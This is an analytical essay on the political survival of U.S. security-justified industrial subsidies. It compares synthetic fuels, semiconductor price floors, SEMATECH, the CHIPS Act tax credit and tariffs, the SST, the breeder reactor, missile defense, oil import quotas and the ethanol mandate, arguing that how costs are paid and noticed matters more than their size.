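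The House voted to abolish the Synthetic Fuels Corporation in the summer of 1985. Dingell, now chairman of the committee responsible for it, joined the effort. So did Mike Synar, an Oklahoma Democrat who called the corporation "the most wasteful and unproductive agency in the federal government". The Los Angeles Times' *House Panel Votes to Abolish Synfuels Corp* reported that the House majority leader, Jim Wright of Texas, had defeated earlier attempts to abolish it and that the Senate had opposed them too. In July, Time magazine reported, the House voted 312 to 111 to remove the corporation's funding.

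| Date | Chamber | Question | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 24, 1984 | House | Bar any cuts to the corporation? | No, 148–261 |
| August 2, 1984 | House | Cut $5 billion and not $10 billion? | Yes, 236–177 |
| October 3, 1984 | Senate | Take back $9 billion? | No, 37–60 |
| July 24, 1985 | House | Prevent a vote on cutting almost everything? | No, 179–251 |
| July 1985 | House | Eliminate the funding? | Yes, 312–111 |
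| October 31, 1985 | Senate | Kill an amendment to take back all but $500 million? | No, 41–58 |

LCV's *Synthetic Fossil Fuel Subsidies* (1985) describes a coalition of environmentalists and fiscal conservatives against the program. The environmentalists objected to air pollution, toxic waste and contaminated groundwater, and to subsidies far larger than federal spending on solar energy and conservation. The conservatives objected to any federal funding of commercial plants. The Heritage Foundation noted that some of the sharpest critics had been early supporters of the Synthetic Fuels Corporation. The corporation closed on April 18, 1986.

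The Senate changed its mind in just over a year, while oil prices fell only modestly. Between the two votes, Great Plains' sponsors defaulted on their federally guaranteed loan in August 1985, and the Senate backed a plan in October to eliminate the federal deficit. The price of oil had weakened the program by 1984, but it probably took the default and the deficit to end it.

### Why a cheaper barrel did so much damage

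Carter's government had tied the nation's security to household energy bills from the beginning. The law that first funded synthetic fuels also paid for help with energy bills for poor and elderly people, which Carter described as "of even more personal importance" in *Remarks on Signing Into Law the Department of the Interior* (1979). If people understand a threat to national security as high energy prices, they may think the threat has ended when prices fall. By 1984 households were getting the relief that the program had promised, but the program had provided hardly any of it.

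The evidence for this mechanism comes from politicians and analysts rather than polls, so it is a better guide to opinion in Washington than among voters. Both groups did agree on it, however. Reagan mentioned the gas lines, and the Heritage Foundation wrote that greater energy efficiency and new oil discoveries outside the Persian Gulf had "dissipated the sense of urgency".

The threat itself had also shrunk. The government's emergency oil stockpile could replace all imports for more than 80 days, up from less than 17 in 1980. But the country still relied on foreign oil, and the price of oil was a poor guide to how much harm a new embargo would do.

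Cheap oil also meant that each barrel of synthetic fuel needed a bigger subsidy, while the windfall tax, the original excuse for such a large budget, brought in less. Reagan pointed out that supporters had promised little or no effect on the deficit. By 1984 tax cuts and military spending had made the deficit large, and the corporation was holding billions of unspent dollars, which made it one of the easiest places to cut.

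The oil price crash came slightly too late to explain the program's loss of support. EBSCO mentions a low of about $7 a barrel, but prices did not collapse until early 1986, after Reagan had signed the program's abolition. When Congress made its first big cut, oil still cost about twice as much as before the Iranian revolution. The biggest change was in price forecasts. In the Carter years, a common forecast for 1990 was about $115 a barrel, which would have made synthetic fuel at $92 a bargain. By 1985, many analysts expected less than $50.

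The synthetic fuels program is therefore a weaker test than Apollo of how household cost affects support. The corporation had paid out very little, so few people can have noticed the cost in their taxes, and opponents could truthfully say that the danger had receded. The program is better evidence of how quickly support can disappear when people can check the threat every week.

### The first attempt, 1944 to the mid-1950s

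The same thing had happened before on a smaller scale, and Gerali calls 1981 "another 1953". In 1944, impressed by Germany's success at fighting almost without crude oil, Congress authorized $30 million over five years for demonstration plants to make fuel from coal and shale, and it later extended the program by eight years. By 1949 a plant could make 200 barrels a day. In 1953 the government abruptly stopped the funding, and by the middle of the decade cheap Middle Eastern oil had ended the remaining enthusiasm.

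The parallel is suggestive, but the first program was tiny, a world war had motivated it, and its results had also disappointed people. Its funding lasted nine years, while the later program's lasted four before the big cut in the 1980s. Other policies meant to address the same dependence on foreign oil, such as import quotas and later the ethanol mandate, lasted longer than either program.

### Was it just badly run?

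Much of what went wrong was the corporation's own fault. By the spring of 1984, its first president had resigned amid allegations that included his charging the corporation $25,000 for interest on his home, and his successor had resigned after two months. According to Time, the second resignation left the board with too few members to conduct business legally. Representative Howard Wolpe called the corporation a "fiscal Frankenstein" and had 188 House signatures on a bill to stop its spending.

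In early 1986, again in Resources, Landsberg named three flaws that predated these events. Congress had ordered production when it should have paid for learning. It had also provided far too much money, which set the scale of the rest of the program. And the managers saw themselves as investment bankers, so they judged applicants by their creditworthiness rather than by what their projects could teach. In his account, falling oil prices exposed these flaws, and the two together caused the collapse.

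The Great Plains plant helps to roughly separate the effects of bad management from those of low prices, because it was the Energy Department's project and had nothing to do with the corporation's scandals. *Synthetic Fuels* (1985), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, found that the plant had met its production criteria by August 1985. Its problem was financial. In March 1983 its sponsors projected losses of $382 million through 1996, and six months later they projected $1.2 billion. The corporation agreed to provide up to $720 million in price guarantees if the plant's debt payments were restructured, but the Energy Department refused because oil and gas prices were too low for the plant to cover its costs. The sponsors then defaulted on $1.54 billion. The plant employed 973 people in and around Beulah, North Dakota, and supported more than 5,000 other jobs, but one town could give the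 program little political support.

Unocal had a guaranteed price for its shale oil but could not get the plant's machinery to work. Cool Water, a small project with a limited guarantee, was doing well. Better managers might therefore have produced more projects like Cool Water, and Congress might have kept a program of that kind. But even better managers probably could not have saved a program of Great Plains' size once oil was cheap.

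### Landsberg's case for keeping it

Landsberg still thought abolition "could prove unwise". The country had vast amounts of coal, its petroleum would eventually run low, and the technology was close to working. He expected coal-based fuel to become competitive as oil prices rose again and builders gained experience. Private companies plan around the prices they expect, so they will not pay for something that might be useful in twenty years. He had argued in 1983 that research should not depend on short-term price changes, and he thought the corporation's troubled history could still be the basis for a fresh start with realistic goals.

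Oil stayed fairly cheap until the 2000s, so big plants opened in 1987 would have lost money for much of their working lives. That counts against the program Congress designed, but less against Landsberg's idea of small plants to show engineers what worked.

Support for research was broader than the votes suggest. The Heritage Foundation accepted that national security might justify basic research. Environmentalists also favored research, and Synar's bill would have kept a $500 million program in the Energy Department. Congress instead assigned $400 million to clean coal-burning technologies, which were only loosely connected to synthetic fuels. According to Gerali, federal spending on synthetic fuel research fell by more than 90 percent from its 1981 level, which ended most of the research that both sides had wanted to keep.

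## How have semiconductor subsidies kept their political support?

Semiconductor subsidies have kept their support partly because few households could see what they cost, while the factories and laboratories they paid for were easy to see. The national security argument also mattered, because it explains why Congress singled out chips. American officials made that argument about Japan in the 1980s and have made it about China since around 2020. Voters don't check the price of chips every week as they do the price of oil, so they had no easy way to tell whether the threat was shrinking.

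A price floor on Japanese memory chips was the only policy in this history that raised costs for buyers who knew exactly what caused the increase, and it lasted less than five years.

### The price floor on memory chips

Memory chips hold the data a computer is working on. Irwin (1996) reports in *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict* that American firms' share of the market for the most common type fell from about 70 percent in 1978 to about 20 percent in 1986, while the Japanese share rose from under 30 percent to about 75. In 1985, the worst year, prices collapsed and every American firm that sold memory on the open market, except Texas Instruments and Micron, stopped selling it. Irwin attributes three-quarters of the industry's lost revenue that year to weak demand and only a quarter to lost market share.

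American firms accused Japan of dumping, which means selling a product abroad for less than it costs to make or sells for at home. Micron, a small company in Idaho, filed the first memory complaint in June 1985, and the Commerce Department then took the unusual step of starting its own case. In May 1986 the House voted 408 to 5 to recommend retaliation if Japan would not open its market. Japan settled that summer, agreeing to end the dumping and, in a secret letter, accepting that foreign firms expected to win slightly more than 20 percent of Japanese chip sales within five years.

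Officials defended the agreement mainly as fair trade, although the Defense Department was already worried about depending on foreign chips. The agreement is therefore more useful for studying what happens when a policy's cost becomes visible than for testing a national security argument.

The Commerce Department set a minimum American price for each Japanese firm every quarter, based on the costs the firm reported. MITI, the Japanese trade ministry, had to make the firms comply. It had no legal power over their output, so it pressed them to make and export fewer chips. The first minimum prices relied on old production data, and by late September 1986 the American price of a 256K memory chip had almost doubled, according to Irwin's longer account of the dispute. Better data brought the price down the next quarter. Then computer sales boomed while Japanese output was still restricted, and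 the price rose from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988. Memory normally gets much cheaper over two years, so the minimum prices and the boom together probably cost buyers more than the $1.30 increase per chip.

The economist Kenneth Flamm estimated that higher chip prices added more than $100 to the price of a $600 personal computer, according to Reason's *When the Chips Are Down*. A rough calculation cited by Irwin puts the loss to American chip buyers at $1.2 billion, while American chip makers gained $260 million and foreign ones $835 million. Baldwin (1994), in *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement*, notes that Japanese firms received most of the extra profit because they made about 90 percent of memory chips. The price floor didn't apply inside Japan, so Japanese computer makers paid less for chips than their American competitors.

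A family buying a computer in 1988 saw a high price but no explanation for it. Computer companies knew that price floors on chips were behind it. They complained within weeks of the first floors and warned that they might have to move production overseas, but they got nowhere for two years because their trade associations also included chip makers or Japanese firms. In early 1989 the heads of IBM, Tandem and Hewlett-Packard founded a new group, the Computer Systems Policy Project, with the chip agreement as its first project. The government's trade negotiators, now facing opposite demands from two American industries, told them to settle it between themselves.

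In October 1990 the two industries declared the price floors a success and proposed to end them. The new agreement of June 1991 dropped the floors but kept the 20 percent target, because the target cost American buyers nothing. Irwin concludes that the floors were not politically sustainable once the industries that bought chips opposed them. Households had also paid part of the cost, but the pressure to end the floors came from companies that could trace the cost and had the money to organize.

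### SEMATECH

The other response to Japan cost taxpayers a little and chip buyers nothing. In August 1987 a group of American chip and computer companies, which soon grew to fourteen, formed SEMATECH, a consortium for research on chip manufacturing. Earlier that year the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, had described the industry's decline as a possible national security issue. Flamm and Wang (2003) say in *SEMATECH Revisited* that the board's report played an important role in the government's decision to pay half of the consortium's cost. Congress authorized the money in that year's defense bill.

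The federal share of Sematech's funding was $100 million a year, or about a dollar for each American household. At its peak, NASA had cost roughly a hundred times as much per household. The local benefits were much easier to notice than this cost. Thirty-six states bid to host the research center (Charles, *36 States Bid for Sematech Center*), and Austin, Texas, won. When the Pentagon released the first payment in May 1988, the stated aim was to overtake Japan. The government expected to pay for four more years and the companies to take over the funding after that (Los Angeles Times, *Defense Dept. Hands Over $100 Million to Sematech*, 1988).

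Federal funding for SEMATECH, planned for five years, lasted nine. In 1992 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, proposed to end the consortium's dedicated funding and make it compete for grants. The companies replied that advanced chips gave American weapons their edge and that a stronger chip industry helped the whole economy, according to GAO's *SEMATECH's Technological Progress and Proposed R&D Program* (1992). GAO found the consortium on schedule, but several members expected it only to catch up with Japan. Ten of the twelve remaining members said they wouldn't pay more to make up for lost federal money, according to Tech Monitor. Congress renewed the funding in 1993.

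A year later SEMATECH announced that it would give up the subsidy, and the federal money ended in fiscal 1996. This was closer to a planned ending than a forced cut, since there was reportedly an informal understanding in 1987 that funding would stop after ten years if the consortium succeeded. The threat had also faded by then. American firms had left memory and done well in more profitable chips such as microprocessors, and Irwin thinks the trade agreement had little to do with it.

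### What SEMATECH did to research spending

Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, tested whether the SEMATECH consortium made its members do more research. Using financial data on 71 American chip companies from 1970 to 1993, they compared six members with non-members, adjusting for each firm's usual research spending, its spending the year before, its age and the industry's good and bad years. Membership lowered a company's research spending by between 1.0 and 1.8 percent of its sales. Taking 1.4 percent as typical, they estimated that members together spent about $300 million a year less than they otherwise would have, equal to 9 percent of the whole sample's research spending.

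A fall in research spending need not be bad. If SEMATECH's fourteen member companies had all been running the same experiments, sharing the results would have given each company the same knowledge for less money. Each member paid 1 percent of its chip sales, up to a limit, and the government roughly matched the total. If all fourteen had been the same size, the consortium's research budget would have equaled 28 percent of one member's sales, and every member could use the results. By Irwin and Klenow's formula, the fall in research spending they measured means that each dollar SEMATECH spent replaced about $1.20 of the members' own research.

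According to the SEMATECH study, the savings from sharing research don't justify a subsidy, because companies would gain by sharing without one. A subsidy would make more sense if it persuaded companies to do research that also helped their competitors and that they would otherwise avoid funding. The study can't settle the question, because companies chose whether to join, the data covered only six of the fourteen members, and the method can't detect any effect on the whole industry.

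Flamm and Wang repeated the exercise with more firms and also found that members spent somewhat less. But they point out that companies jointly funding research of general benefit can also end up spending less, so the fall doesn't show what kind of research SEMATECH was doing. They put more weight on the fact that members paid in more after 1996 than before, without any federal match. This is good evidence that the research was useful to them. It also suggests that the subsidy was no longer necessary by the time it ended, though it may have been needed at the start.

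### The CHIPS Act

By 2020 the rival was China, which claims Taiwan as its territory. Most of the world's most advanced chips came from Taiwan, and a war or blockade there could cut off the supply. President Joe Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act on August 9, 2022. It provided $52.7 billion, including $39 billion, mostly in grants, to help companies build factories in the United States. Most of the rest was for research. Congress appropriated all five years of this money at once, so later Congresses didn't have to vote for it again.

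The act also created a tax credit worth 25 percent of what a company invests in a chip plant. The two kinds of support work quite differently:

- For a grant, officials choose a company, negotiate the terms and announce the amount. The total is limited to what Congress has appropriated.
- For the credit, any company that builds a qualifying plant takes a share of the cost off its taxes, and the government pays it the difference if it owes too little. Nobody has to select the project, and there is no limit on the total.

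The tax credit was worth $2.5 billion on a $10 billion plant. Grants generally covered a smaller share of a project's cost, but they were the part officials announced at press conferences.

The science half of the act mostly authorized spending. It set targets of well over $100 billion for the government's research agencies, but Congress later appropriated far less. Backers had used the race with China to argue for both halves, so that argument alone did not guarantee the money.

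The Senate passed the CHIPS and Science Act by 64 to 33 on July 27, 2022, with 17 Republicans in favor. The House passed it the next day by 243 to 187, with 24 Republicans in favor, about one in nine. House Republican leaders had urged their members to vote no after Senate Democrats announced a deal on a separate climate and health spending bill. For most House Republicans, then, the security argument was not strong enough to outweigh the dispute over that bill.

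Supporters appealed to both national security and local factories. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned about dependence on Taiwan, and companies that accepted grants had to promise not to expand advanced production in China for ten years. That condition is hard to explain except on security grounds. But a few weeks before the vote, Intel postponed the groundbreaking for its new Ohio plant to pressure Congress, and Ohio's Rob Portman was one of the 17 Republican senators who voted for the bill. We can't tell from the votes how much each argument counted, because many lawmakers had both reasons.

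### A new president changes the form

The first serious threat to the CHIPS Act came in November 2024, when House Speaker Mike Johnson, campaigning in upstate New York, said that Republicans would probably try to repeal it. Micron was planning a huge memory factory nearby. Within hours, Johnson took the remark back and said he only wanted to streamline the law.

In March 2025 President Donald Trump told Congress that the CHIPS Act was "a horrible, horrible thing" and that lawmakers should get rid of it and use whatever money was left to reduce the debt. He argued that tariffs would bring the factories without the government paying for them.

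Little of the CHIPS Act grant money was left to cut, because the Biden administration had signed contracts for about $33 billion of it before leaving office. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation, by contrast, still held billions in unspent money when Congress turned against it. Congress never voted to repeal the CHIPS Act. In July 2025 Republicans, most of whom had opposed the subsidy in 2022, raised its least visible part, the tax credit, from 25 to 35 percent in a tax and spending law that no Democrat supported.

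In August 2025 the administration turned its remaining grants to Intel into a stock purchase. Intel still got the $8.9 billion, but the government received about 10 percent of the company in return. The money consisted of $5.7 billion in grants that Intel had won but not yet received and $3.2 billion from a program to make secure chips for the military. Trump presented the purchase as a good deal for taxpayers, who now owned something for their money.

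The same month, the Commerce Department took back up to $7.4 billion from Natcast, a nonprofit the Biden administration had set up to run a national chip research center. The department said the arrangement was illegal, not that it was too expensive. This is the best candidate for the act's first binding cut. It came three years after the act's launch and reduced research funding while support for factories was growing. Research on synthetic fuels had also lost funding, although many of that program's critics had wanted to keep the research.

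### Tariffs that avoid the shopper

In January 2026 the administration put a 25 percent tariff on some advanced chips under Section 232 of a 1962 trade law, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. The government was already using export controls to keep AI chips from China, and it now cited security to justify taxing imported chips.

The tariff is much narrower than its rate suggests. According to Stan's *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (2026), it covers only powerful processors of the kind that AI systems use, with seven exemptions based on how buyers use them. One is for consumer electronics and another is for data centers in the United States, the main customers for such chips. An analysis for the Computer and Communications Industry Association estimated that ending the data center exemption would cost the economy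 $90 billion a year and eliminate 243,000 jobs. The association represents companies that own large data centers, so it had an interest in a high estimate. The Commerce Department's review of the exemption was due on July 1 but had not appeared by late August.

Officials have also been planning a wider tariff. *US considers sweeping new tariffs on foreign semiconductors* (Ramesh, 2026) describes an August proposal that would have covered consumer electronics and servers. In early September Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that a broad tariff was coming but that companies committed to manufacturing in the United States would be exempt (Law360, *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*). Such an exemption works like a subsidy, because a company that builds an American plant avoids a tax its competitors pay, but no payment to the company appears in the federal budget.

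Buyers would pay for that subsidy through higher prices. *US plan for broader chip tariffs would deepen protectionism* (Ma, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, quotes analysts who predict higher costs throughout the supply chain. They have an interest in opposing the policy, but the price floors of the 1980s had much the same effect. A tariff on laptops and phones would add to the rise in memory prices since 2025, so shoppers might well notice it.

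The wider tariff could still be some way off. In late November the administration announced tariffs on countries it accuses of overproduction but left out chips because Section 232 already covered them, 안 (2026) reported in the Korean newspaper Electronic Times.

### The credit that expires on December 31

Companies have to begin construction by the end of 2026 to qualify for the tax credit. On November 19 Senators John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, and Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced a bill to extend the deadline by five years. The Korean outlet iNews24 noted in its report on the bill that Samsung's main American plants are in Texas and those of the Taiwanese company TSMC are in Arizona (박 2026, *관세로 압박하고 세액공제 연장 추진…美 반도체 투자 유치 총력*). The leaders of both parties on the Senate's tax-writing committee had already said in August that they wanted an extension.

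The chip industry has lobbied for the tax credit all year. SEMI, a trade group for companies that supply chip factories, wrote to Congress in May and brought its members' tax executives to the Capitol in July, as Read describes in *SEMI Brings Semiconductor Industry Tax Leaders to Capitol Hill*. SEMI also wants Congress to extend the credit to materials, gases, chemicals and chip design, which would give more companies in more places a reason to defend it.

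Pat Gelsinger, who ran Intel when it won its grants, has cited competition with China in arguing that the tax credit should be extended until 2032. He wrote in November that China made almost none of the world's flat-panel displays in 2004 but, after heavy government support, made 72 percent of the world's LCD screens by 2024, and that it was now doing the same with chips. China's latest national chip fund has about $47.5 billion, more than the $39 billion the United States set aside for factories. Gelsinger said tariffs could not replace the credit, because tariffs give companies a reason to build in the United States while the credit makes building there affordable.

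Since the 2022 act passed, companies have announced more than 160 chip projects in 30 states, worth over $825 billion. If all of that qualified for a 35 percent credit, the credit would cost about $290 billion, more than seven times the act's factory money. The real cost will be much lower, because companies don't build everything they announce and some of the spending isn't eligible. But the credit has no cap, and a subsidy that could cost this much would normally cause a budget fight.

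### Did voters notice?

The public probably did not notice the cost, since both a defender and a critic of the tax credit complained that it was getting little attention. Gelsinger, who supports the credit, wrote in his November article that hardly anyone was talking about its expiry. The same month, Michel (2026), in *CHIPS Act Tax Credit*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, called it a data center subsidy that no one was talking about and urged Congress to let it expire.

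This evidence is about debate in Washington, and polls would be a better guide to what voters know. As with polls on the moon landing, even a large majority for the CHIPS Act would be hard to interpret unless the question gave the price. To judge whether voters had noticed the cost, pollsters would have to ask people to estimate it.

The different forms of support can at least be compared by who paid and who could tell.

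| Support | Who pays | Who notices the cost | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price floors, 1986 | Buyers of memory chips | Computer makers, very clearly | Dropped in 1991 |
| SEMATECH, 1987 | Taxpayers, $100 million a year | Almost nobody | Federal money ended in 1996, largely as planned |
| Factory grants, 2022 | Taxpayers, up to $39 billion | People who follow the budget | Mostly under contract by 2025; Intel's became shares |
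| Tax credit, 2022 | Taxpayers, no fixed limit | Almost nobody | Raised to 35 percent in 2025 |
| Chip tariffs, 2026 | Importers and their customers | Few people, because of the exemptions | In force, with wider ones planned |

### Security, or hidden costs and visible factories?

One reading is that the national security argument held. Support for the chip industry survived a president who wanted to abolish the act, while China was still investing heavily and Taiwan was still vulnerable. Support for SEMATECH ended after the Japanese threat had faded, as we should expect if security was the real reason. Both administrations since 2022 have also kept using the argument, although they agreed about little else. A wish for local factories can't explain why chips got so much more help than furniture or washing machines, which also employ people in many districts.

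The other reading is that the national security argument was never really tested, because ordinary people could see the plants but not what they cost. The price floors were the only policy whose cost was obvious to people with political influence, and the only one that opponents managed to end. Johnson withdrew his remark about repealing the CHIPS Act in a region that was expecting a factory. Mike Braun voted against the act as a senator for Indiana, then as governor took part in the groundbreaking for a memory plant built there by the Korean company SK Hynix. The parts of the act without factories, the research center and the science budgets, did worst, even though research matters at least as much as construction in a long technology race.

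The second reading seems to better explain which kinds of support survived, while the first better explains why the government supported chips at all. The two also overlap, since a security argument is easier to keep making when listeners don't notice what the program costs them, and lawmakers with a plant in their state have good reason to find it convincing. The chip subsidies are therefore good evidence that the argument can outlast a change of party, but they don't tell us much about whether it can withstand a visible cost.

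The change of party did alter who pays. Biden's grants came from taxpayers, were limited in size and carried conditions. Trump's administration has preferred a larger tax credit, a share in Intel, and tariffs that fall on buyers. The tariffs carry the most political risk, and the exemptions for consumer electronics and data centers suggest that officials know it. Michel's article is an attempt to make the tax credit politically risky too, by linking a little-known subsidy to data centers, which many people already dislike.

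## Which programs outlasted their security argument, and which were cut in spite of it?

Missile defense and the corn ethanol mandate have both outlasted the danger that first justified them. Congress canceled the American supersonic airliner even though both of its foreign rivals were already flying. Comparing these three programs and two others with Apollo, synthetic fuels and chips suggests that how long a program lasts depends more on how people pay for it than on how much they pay.

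### The supersonic transport, 1963–1971

The supersonic transport, or SST, was a planned American airliner that would fly faster than sound and compete with the Anglo-French Concorde and the Soviet Tu-144. In June 1963, a day after Pan American disclosed that it had taken options on six Concordes, Kennedy asked Congress and the country to invest what was needed to keep America's lead in long-range aircraft. Officials talked mostly about exports and prestige, but according to *The Supersonic Transport*, a history of scientists' part in the SST dispute, Americans in those years saw a possible security threat in any technology they didn't lead.

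Taxpayers were to cover 75 percent of the cost of the U.S. supersonic transport program, but the government raised its share to 90 percent after the manufacturers balked (Bugos 1976, *The U.S. Supersonic Transport Program 1961-1971*). The program cost about $1 billion in all, or $16 per household over eight years, an amount hardly anyone would have noticed.

The noise was much harder to ignore. A supersonic plane drags a shock wave along its whole route, and people in a strip tens of miles wide hear it as an explosion. In 1964 the Federal Aviation Agency exposed Oklahoma City to eight sonic booms a day for five months. It received more than 15,000 complaints, and only 73 percent of the residents polled thought they could learn to live with the noise. Boeing then found that its planned movable wings were too heavy, and its new design produced a boom about 40 percent stronger.

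Funding probably peaked around 1967. Congress trimmed the request by a tenth in 1969, and in December 1970 the Senate voted 52 to 41 to end funding. The House disagreed, and a stopgap law kept the program going until March 30, 1971, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *FY 1971 DOT Appropriations Act* (2023). That month both chambers voted against it. The House reversed its vote in May, but the Senate refused again by 58 to 37 (Voteview's *92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 54* (1971)). The first serious cut came after almost eight years and ended the program.

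Bugos lists the Senate's reasons as noise, possible damage to the ozone layer and climate, poor commercial prospects, and doubts about spending public money on a plane for a small group of travelers.

### The Clinch River breeder reactor, 1971–1983

A breeder reactor makes more nuclear fuel than it uses, by turning the common form of uranium into plutonium. In June 1971 Nixon promised that the country would demonstrate one by 1980. The plant, planned for the Clinch River in Tennessee, was meant to address the threat of an energy shortage. The Atomic Energy Commission expected so many nuclear plants that cheap uranium would run out. In 1974 it forecast about 2,000 gigawatts of nuclear power by 2008, about 20 times the actual figure, according to *Fast Reactor Development in the United States* (Cochran, Feiveson and von Hippel, 2009).

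The estimated cost rose from $699 million in 1972 to more than $4 billion in 1983. Electric utilities had promised a fixed sum, so taxpayers had to cover nearly all of the increase. Even so, $4 billion came to less than $50 per household, spread over more than a decade.

The first binding cut came in March 1977, almost six years after the launch, when President Carter suspended licensing of the Clinch River breeder reactor, which kept construction from starting. He was acting on a competing security argument, the government's fear that other countries would follow India, which had set off a nuclear explosion in 1974 using plutonium it had separated with American help. Congress kept funding the reactor anyway. In a *Clinch River Breeder Reactor Statement* archived by the American Presidency Project, Carter complained that the law compelled him to spend $15 million a month on it.

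Reagan restarted licensing of the Clinch River breeder reactor in 1981. The Senate kept the plant's funding by 49 votes to 48 in 1982, then refused further funding by 56 to 40 in October 1983. Sokolski (2019), in *The Rise and Demise of the Clinch River Breeder Reactor*, recalls that many House members had traded their votes for public works in their districts. He worked for the senator who led the final vote against the plant, and he credits much of the result to having turned the Heritage Foundation against it. By then uranium was plentiful, the plant's cost had soared and the federal deficit was large, and these causes were probably more important.

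### Missile defense, since 1983

In March 1983 Reagan proposed a system to shoot down Soviet nuclear missiles in flight, and critics soon called it Star Wars. Taxpayers paid for it through the defense budget, where few would have noticed the cost. Congress gave Reagan less than he asked for, but the program grew quickly for several years.

The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. By 1993 the U.S. government had given up on a shield against a massive attack and renamed the office in charge, so the first binding cut came no more than ten years after the program began. Later systems were meant to stop a few missiles from a less advanced country such as North Korea.

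Missile defense has outlasted the case Reagan made for it, though perhaps not every reasonable case. The Soviet Union collapsed, but other countries with missiles replaced it as the threat, and the program never ended. The agency responsible for missile defense received about $9.2 billion in fiscal 2021, roughly $70 per household. In January 2025 Trump ordered a far larger system, later named Golden Dome, to defend against threats that once again included major powers. The White House has estimated its cost at $175 billion and the Congressional Budget Office at $1.2 trillion, so funding has probably not peaked.

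### Oil import quotas, 1959–1973

President Dwight Eisenhower limited oil imports in 1959, arguing that relying on foreign oil threatened national security. From 1962, the limit was 12.2 percent of domestic production. Foreign oil was cheaper, so the limit kept prices higher for American consumers.

*The oil import question* (1970), a Cabinet task force report, estimated that the oil import quotas had cost consumers about $5 billion in 1969, or roughly $80 per household. But Americans used about 5 billion barrels of oil that year, so the quotas added only about $1 to the price of a barrel, or less than 2.5 cents a gallon.

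The task force recommended replacing the quotas with a tariff of $1.45 a barrel. The secretaries of the interior and commerce and the chairman of the Federal Power Commission dissented in a *Minority Report*, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian. They complained that the tariff would amount to fixing prices, though the quotas also held prices up, less openly. Nixon kept the quotas.

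Nixon lifted the oil import quotas in April 1973, when American wells could no longer meet demand. The program's first binding cut, after 14 years, was therefore its end. The danger the quotas were meant to address was growing, and six months later Arab producers stopped selling oil to the United States.

### The corn ethanol mandate, since 2005

A 2005 law requires fuel companies to blend a minimum amount of renewable fuel into what they sell, and most of that fuel has been corn ethanol. The security argument for the law was dependence on imported oil. In 2007 Congress raised the target to 36 billion gallons by 2022 in the Energy Independence and Security Act.

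Drivers pay any extra cost of the ethanol mandate at the pump, and people who buy meat or feed livestock pay when ethanol makes corn more expensive. None of them sees these costs listed separately on a bill. The mandate mostly benefits corn growers and ethanol producers. Ethanol output rose from 1.6 billion gallons in 2000 to 15.8 billion in 2019.

The Environmental Protection Agency made the first binding cut to the Renewable Fuel Standard in 2015, ten years after the program's launch. It set the requirement below the level in the law, largely because the fuel market could not easily absorb more ethanol. By 2017 the requirement for corn ethanol had reached its legal ceiling of 15 billion gallons a year. The United States became a net exporter of petroleum in 2020, but the mandate is still in force after 21 years. Its supporters cite rural jobs and cleaner air as well as energy security.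 Congress's auditors concluded in 2016 that the program was unlikely to meet its goal for cutting greenhouse gases.

### Why a few winners can beat millions of payers

The economist Mancur Olson explained this kind of survival in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When a group wins a shared benefit, each member gains whether or not they helped. In a large group whose members each have little at stake, nearly everyone therefore leaves the work to someone else.

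Abolishing the oil quotas would have saved a household about $80 a year, whether or not it wrote to Congress. A company pumping 1,000 barrels a day earned about $365,000 more a year because of the quotas, easily enough to pay for a lobbyist.

The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. When a few people benefit and everyone pays a little, as with the quotas and the ethanol mandate, the beneficiaries usually face little organized opposition. When the costs and benefits both fall on a few people, two organized groups fight each other, as American chip makers and computer makers did over the price floor on memory chips.

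Ending a program like the SST takes a lot from a few people and saves everyone else a little. Wilson thought such a change usually needs someone willing to work for the scattered majority. Several such people opposed the SST, including William Shurcliff, who helped run a physics laboratory near Boston. He spent four or five hours most weekday evenings writing press releases and letters to the 4,000 members of his Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom.

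R. Douglas Arnold argues that voters won't punish anyone for a program's costs until opponents connect those costs to a decision. Opponents of the supersonic transport (SST) made that connection. The Department of Transportation had sent every member of Congress a map of the money that SST subcontracts would bring to their state. George Eads, a Princeton economist, drew another map that compared this money with each state's share of the taxes, and it showed that all but a few states would pay more than they received. In 1967 Senator William Proxmire of Wisconsin had found only 19 votes against the SST, and Senator Warren Magnuson of Washington, Boeing's home state, boasted that he could have had half of those if he had needed them. Three years later 52 senators voted against it. An aide to Magnuson later said that trading votes works on small issues but fails on those that draw national attention.

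Before the March 1971 vote on the SST, Nixon wrote to Senator Margaret Chase Smith of Maine that he was pleased to save a naval shipyard on her state's border from closing. She showed the letter to reporters and voted against the plane, according to Time's *How the SST Died*.

Arnold's argument also works in the other direction, because supporters can choose a form of payment that is hard to trace. Ethanol offers an unusually good comparison, because the same industry received two kinds of support backed by the same security argument. Until the end of 2011, it had both a mandate that guaranteed its sales and a tax credit of 45 cents a gallon for companies that blended ethanol into gasoline. The credit cost the government about $6 billion a year. Congress let it expire during a fight over the deficit but kept the mandate, which costs the budget almost nothing. The comparison is imperfect,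 though, because the industry needed the credit less once it had the mandate.

### What Cohen and Noll found

In *The Technology Pork Barrel* (1991), the economists Linda Cohen and Roger Noll and their colleagues studied how politics shaped six federal efforts to develop technology for commercial use: the SST, communications satellites, the space shuttle, the breeder reactor, solar cells and synthetic fuels. Cohen told the journalist Anne Michaud that only the satellites had been worth their cost (Michaud, *Linda R. Cohen, Associate professor of economics, UC Irvine*). She also considered solar cells a technical success, although they had not yet produced a large industry.

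Cohen considered the other four programs failures because officials continued them after getting evidence against them. She did not fault them for failing to produce something that would sell, since a government can reasonably pay to find out whether a technology works. By 1975 it was clear that demand for electricity was growing more slowly than planners had assumed, that uranium was not scarce, and that the boom in orders for ordinary reactors had ended. The government still kept trying to build Clinch River for another eight years, and it cut research on breeder reactors to help pay for it.

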